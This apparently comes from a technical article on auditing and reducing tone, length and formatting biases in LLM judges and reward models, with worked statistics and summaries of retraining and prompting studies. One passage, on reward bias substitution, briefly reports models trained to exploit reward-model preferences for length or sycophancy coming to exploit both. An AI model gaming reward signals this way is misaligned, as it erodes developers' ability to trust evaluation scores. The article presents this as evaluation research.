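Here $I$ is a range of confidence, such as 60 to 70 percent. Among the comparisons in group $g$ where the judge's confidence is in that range, $\bar{y}_{g,I}$ is the share in which people preferred the first response, and $\bar{p}_{g,I}$ is the judge's average probability. The experiments covered position, length and model family, not warmth. Error typically fell by about 64 percent for position, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for model family, and accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

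This approach can miss tone bias that a judge shares with human raters. Suppose people choose the warmer of two otherwise identical answers 60 percent of the time. A judge that gives the warm answer a 60 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, so its bias by this formula is zero, but a tone perturbation test would still show that it favours warmth. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* acknowledges that the method inherits the limitations of human preference labels and doesn't identify whether an attribute causes the judge's verdict.

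### The residual bias audit

An audit of residual bias is a tone perturbation test with the neutralization procedure in the middle:

1. Before collecting ratings, choose which tones to test and the largest residual effect that would be acceptable.
2. Write right and wrong answers to many questions in warm and neutral versions, and check the pairs as in any tone test.
3. Have raters score both versions without neutralization.
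4. Pass both versions through the whole procedure, exactly as it will run in practice.
5. Obtain the final scores from different people, or from an LLM judge in new conversations.
6. Subtract each neutral version's score from its warm version's, and average the differences before and after neutralization.
7. Compare how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones before and after.

The raw effect and the residual effect are

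$$\Delta_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S(w_i) - S(u_i)\right] \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[S_N(w_i) - S_N(u_i)\right]$$

Here $w_i$ and $u_i$ are the warm and neutral versions of answer $i$, $S$ is the ordinary score, and $S_N$ is the final score after neutralization. For a plain-style rewriter $P$, $S_N(w) = S(P(w))$. For a regression adjustment, $S_N(w) = S(w) - \gamma\,t(w)$, where $t$ measures the answer's warmth and $\gamma$ is the estimated number of points per unit of warmth. For a retrained judge, $S_N$ is the new judge's score.

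The neutral version has to go through the neutralizing procedure too. Suppose a plain-style rewriter fixes clumsy phrasing and so raises any answer's score by 0.05 points. If only the warm version is rewritten, those 0.05 points will look like leftover warmth bias.

An experimenter who adjusts scores by regression has to estimate $\gamma$ from answers outside the audit. If $\gamma$ is estimated from the audit's own pairs, the adjustment will subtract exactly the average score difference within the pairs, and the residual effect will be zero even if the adjustment fails on other answers.

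### Why a tone classifier can't replace the raters

A classifier, a program that labels text as warm or neutral, can label a rewritten response neutral even if its tone still affects raters, because they may respond to something the classifier doesn't detect. A developer who relies on the classifier and skips the final ratings could miss this remaining bias.

Suppose the rewriter drops the "about" from "about 93 °C" in the warm answer but keeps it in the neutral one. A classifier would label both neutral, but a rater who likes certainty would still score the one without "about" higher.

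A label also hides differences of degree. If the classifier calls a text warm when the probability of that label is above 50 percent, a rewriter could pass by lowering the probability from 95 to 45 percent. If the neutral versions were at 5 percent, a clear difference in tone would remain. Automatic measures can even rank texts in the wrong order, as the warmth score that Shi and colleagues tested often did.

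A classifier can also find traces of tone that hardly affect scores, like the signs of scholarly wording that Xu and colleagues found inside a judge. Classifiers can help pick out failed rewrites to inspect, but only ratings can measure the remaining effect of tone.

### A worked example

Suppose an audit of a plain-style rewriter finds a raw effect of 0.40 points on a five-point accuracy scale and a residual effect of 0.08, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.15 for the residual effect. The experimenter had set a margin of 0.10.

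A fifth of the bias remains (0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20), but the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, even if the raw effect of 0.40 is exactly right. The result also fails the equivalence test, which requires the whole interval to be within the 0.10 margin. The estimate of 0.08 is within it, but the interval extends to 0.15.

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, about 550 pairs would give an interval this wide. If the estimate stayed at 0.08, lowering the upper end to 0.10 would take about 6,800 pairs. Improving the rewriter would probably be cheaper than collecting that many. If that reduced the residual effect to 0.02, the same 550 pairs would give an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which passes.

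The remaining 0.08 could mean that every pair keeps a fifth of the original effect, or that the rewriter makes four pairs in five identical and fails completely on the rest. Comparing the rewritten texts word for word would show which is true. If some pairs failed completely, the experimenter should look for what they have in common.

If the score gap between right and wrong answers also falls from 1.6 points to 1.3, while the spread of scores is otherwise unchanged, the rewriter has removed information that helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones. It may have cut a line of working that exposed a mistake, or a hedge that warned of one.

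If we treat the points as Bradley-Terry scores and assume that warmth helps right and wrong answers equally, the right answer has the following chances of winning.

| Comparison | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers originally in the same tone | 83% | 79% |
| Right answer neutral, wrong answer warm | 77% | 77% |
| Right answer warm, wrong answer neutral | 88% | 80% |

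The original tone matters much less after rewriting, but correct answers don't win noticeably more often in any row. A developer who only wants to select correct answers would do better without this rewriter. Someone comparing a warm chatbot with a plain one might still accept the loss in accuracy for a fairer comparison.

A smaller gap between the scores of right and wrong answers doesn't always make the scores less useful. If a procedure shrinks all the scores towards the middle, the random variation shrinks too, and right answers outscore wrong ones as often as before. The experimenter should therefore measure how often this happens as well as the size of the gap. A procedure that gave every answer 3 points would leave no tone bias, but its scores would be useless.

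### How a small average can hide a bias

In the hypothetical crossed design described earlier, warmth added 0.2 points to the scores of correct answers and 0.6 to the scores of wrong ones. A regression that ignored correctness would estimate the effect at 0.4 and subtract that from every warm answer's score.

| | Neutral | Warm, after adjustment | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 |
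| Wrong answers | 2.6 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Gap between them | 1.6 | 1.2 | |

After the adjustment, the average effect of tone is zero, but warm wrong answers still score too high and warm correct ones now score too low. The gap between correct and wrong warm answers is unchanged at 1.2 points.

Effects can cancel out between raters too. Suppose annotators are told to ignore friendliness. Half of them overcorrect, taking 0.3 points off warm answers, while the other half still add 0.3. The average effect is zero, but the score of any one answer depends on who rated it. An audit should report the residual effect separately for right and wrong answers, for different subjects, and for different groups of raters, all chosen in advance. These estimates will be less precise than the overall average, so the audit needs more pairs.

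A procedure can also overcorrect, so that raters penalise a tone they used to reward. In a similar case involving length, *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses. Some of this training seems to have produced the opposite bias, a preference for concise wrong answers over correct ones. An equivalence test can detect overcorrection because its margin applies in both directions, whereas a one-sided test for a remaining preference for warmth would miss it.

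An audit that tests only warmth can't show whether assertive or apologetic wording still affects the scores. A rewriter that deletes praise, for example, may leave "definitely" in place. Yin and colleagues tested a separate program trained to detect four biases, including a preference for positive sentiment, and gave its feedback to the judges. When the cue was confident wording, which the program hadn't been trained on, two of the three judges became slightly less accurate, one falling from 92.4 to 91.4 percent and the other from 92.8 to 91.6. Changes of five or six answers in 500 could be chance, but the training clearly didn't carry over to confident wording.

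Untested tones matter more when the scores are used to train another model, because training reinforces whatever still earns a high score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias can push the model to exploit others. It cites earlier work in which a model trained to exploit only a preference for length, or only one for sycophancy, came to exploit both. A developer who removes a reward for warmth should therefore check whether the trained model becomes wordier or more assertive instead.

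### Retraining reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to stop favouring five features, including flattery. They first looked for the source of the biases in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5 percent of the time, so a reward model could have learned to favour lists regardless of their content.

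To break such links, the researchers took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the response annotators had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other one. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons so that the training data didn't become too unusual.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often the reward models and people chose the version with the feature, called the skew difference, fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed, although the researchers call RewardBench a coarse measure of usefulness.

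The average hides large differences between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points (from 40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (from 12.6% to 17.3%) |

Most of the improvement was on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement increased for flattery, the closest of the five to warmth. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had already chosen flattering responses less often than people did. If the comparison used the same 85 pairs as the human figure, the increase is only about three pairs and may be due to chance. Even so, the result is no evidence that retraining brought the reward models closer to people on flattery.

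Whether that is a failure depends on the developer's goal. A reward model should choose flattering responses as often as people do if the goal is to reproduce people's choices, or in 50 percent of well-matched pairs if the goal is for flattery to make no difference. In this experiment the two rates happened to be almost the same, and the retraining probably moved the reward models further below both.

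### Did bias-aware training go too far?

Zhou and colleagues retrained LLM judges and reward models. They had GPT-4o write plausible responses that contained subtle mistakes and emphasised a misleading feature, such as an assertive tone. They first trained the LLM judges on examples of GPT-4o's reasoning about such cases, then rewarded them for each correct choice between responses. They trained the reward models to score the good response above several bad ones at once.

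The table compares this bias-aware training with ordinary training. A lower Bias Sensitivity Rate means the added features turned fewer correct choices into wrong ones. JudgeBench is a separate set of difficult comparisons with clear right answers.

| Judge | Training | Right on original pairs | Right on altered pairs | Bias Sensitivity Rate | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5 7B) | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
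| | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| | Bias-aware | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Reward model (Qwen2.5 7B) | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| | Bias-aware | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Reward model (Llama 3.1 8B) | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| | Bias-aware | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

Ordinary training alone lowered the LLM judge's rate from 26.9 to 20.7 percent, so the 10.8 percent rate after bias-aware training should be compared with 20.7. The reward models improved more, and their rates after bias-aware training were about a third of those after ordinary training. All these figures combine several biases, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reducing assertiveness or sentiment bias.

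After bias-aware training, all three judges did better on the altered pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored the added features should do about equally well on both. The published rates imply that the LLM judge changed roughly 350 choices from right to wrong and 590 from wrong to right, so the features that used to mislead it now seem to improve its accuracy.

This could be overcorrection. In the altered pairs, the misleading feature usually favours the worse response, and the new training examples also put it in bad responses, so a judge could do well by learning that assertive answers tend to be wrong. But the filtering by Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have made the altered pairs easier. Testing the judge on pairs where the better response is assertive and the worse one hesitant would distinguish the two explanations. An overcorrected judge would make more mistakes on these pairs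 than on the original ones.

Compared with ordinary training, bias-aware training also lowered agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench by 2.6 to 4.0 points and accuracy on the original pairs by 1.0 to 2.6 points. These losses may be avoidable. When Zhou and colleagues added the new examples but kept the reward model's ordinary training objective, the Qwen model's score on JudgeBench rose from 60.9 to 63.1 percent. Its Bias Sensitivity Rate was 14.4 percent, only slightly higher than with the full method.

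Training the LLM judge on more biased examples didn't help. The rate of 10.8 percent came from training with one biased comparison for every four ordinary ones. With equal numbers of each, the rate was 11.9 percent, and agreement with people on RMB, another benchmark, fell from 60.7 to 53.2 percent. Too much training against irrelevant features apparently made the judge worse at recognising relevant ones.

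### Warning a judge about tone

Warning a judge about a bias takes much less work than retraining the judge. Yin and colleagues tried two methods on three LLM judges. In one, the prompt described the bias before the judge compared the answers. In the other, the judge chose an answer, reviewed that choice for signs of the bias, and then chose again. The table shows how often each judge picked the wrong answer.

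| Misleading cue | Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning first | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Positive sentiment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 13.8% | 14.0% | 10.6% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 21.1% | 18.8% | 17.5% |

Both methods roughly halved the errors of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma when the wrong answer sounded confident. Claude made only about five errors in 500 to begin with, so it had little room to improve. The gains were smaller for sentiment, and the warning didn't help gpt-oss-120b.

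A judge can make mistakes for reasons unrelated to tone, so the remaining errors don't measure residual bias. If gpt-oss-120b would also get 3.8 percent of the same questions wrong with plainly worded answers, the review has removed the whole tone effect, but if it would get only 1 percent wrong, much of the effect remains.

The confidence test also can't detect overcorrection. The wrong answer was always the confident one, so a judge that always chose the more hesitant answer would get a perfect score. An audit would also need to include confident right answers and hesitant wrong ones.

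The review may work even when nobody knows which bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude to check for "any systematic bias", its error rate on the sentiment test was 9.8 percent, slightly lower than when they named the bias. The review was less effective against invented citations, where Claude initially made 106 errors. A review that named the bias corrected 28 of them, while a warning beforehand corrected 62. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fake but still judged its first choice to be unbiased. For some cues, then, it is better to warn the judge before it reaches a verdict.

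### When better scores don't mean less bias

A judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five LLM judges. It covered biases related to formatting, length, position and model origin, but not warmth. To measure formatting bias, it used pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, bold text and lists. The bias score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose, so 0 means no preference on average.

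| Strategy, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Agreement with people | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 58.0% | 0.68 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| Reasoning and a scoring guide, with both orders compared | 69.5% | 0.73 |

The last strategy raised agreement with people the most, but the preference for markdown was slightly stronger than before. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have picked that strategy and might have assumed that the bias had fallen.

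Soumik also found that one strategy, running each comparison in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed, lost information. On a benchmark where one response is clearly better and the other is only superficially attractive, this lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct answers from 73.4 to 62.3 percent. Many of the ties had replaced a correct verdict. Soumik recommends either giving all responses the same formatting before judging or telling judges to ignore formatting. The study didn't test the first option, which is close to plain-style rewriting.

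The bias before neutralization also needs careful measurement. NCSOFT is a reward model designed to correct several supposed biases in an older one, FsfairX, including a preference for length. Comparing the scores of naturally long and short responses suggested that it had considerably reduced the length bias. When Reber and colleagues used double rewriting instead, they found a smaller reduction, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

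Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent length bias may come from other differences between long and short responses rather than from length itself. As an invented example, suppose that neutralization reduces the measured length bias from 0.80 to 0.30 in the simple comparison, but from 0.20 to 0.15 when measured by double rewriting. The simple comparison suggests that most of the bias has gone, but three quarters of the actual effect of length remains.

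NCSOFT's training data came from OffsetBias, a collection in which the rejected responses look good but contain serious errors. When Zhou and colleagues tried the same collection on their own reward models, the Bias Sensitivity Rate fell only from 33.3 to 29.6 percent for Qwen and from 31.2 to 27.7 percent for Llama.
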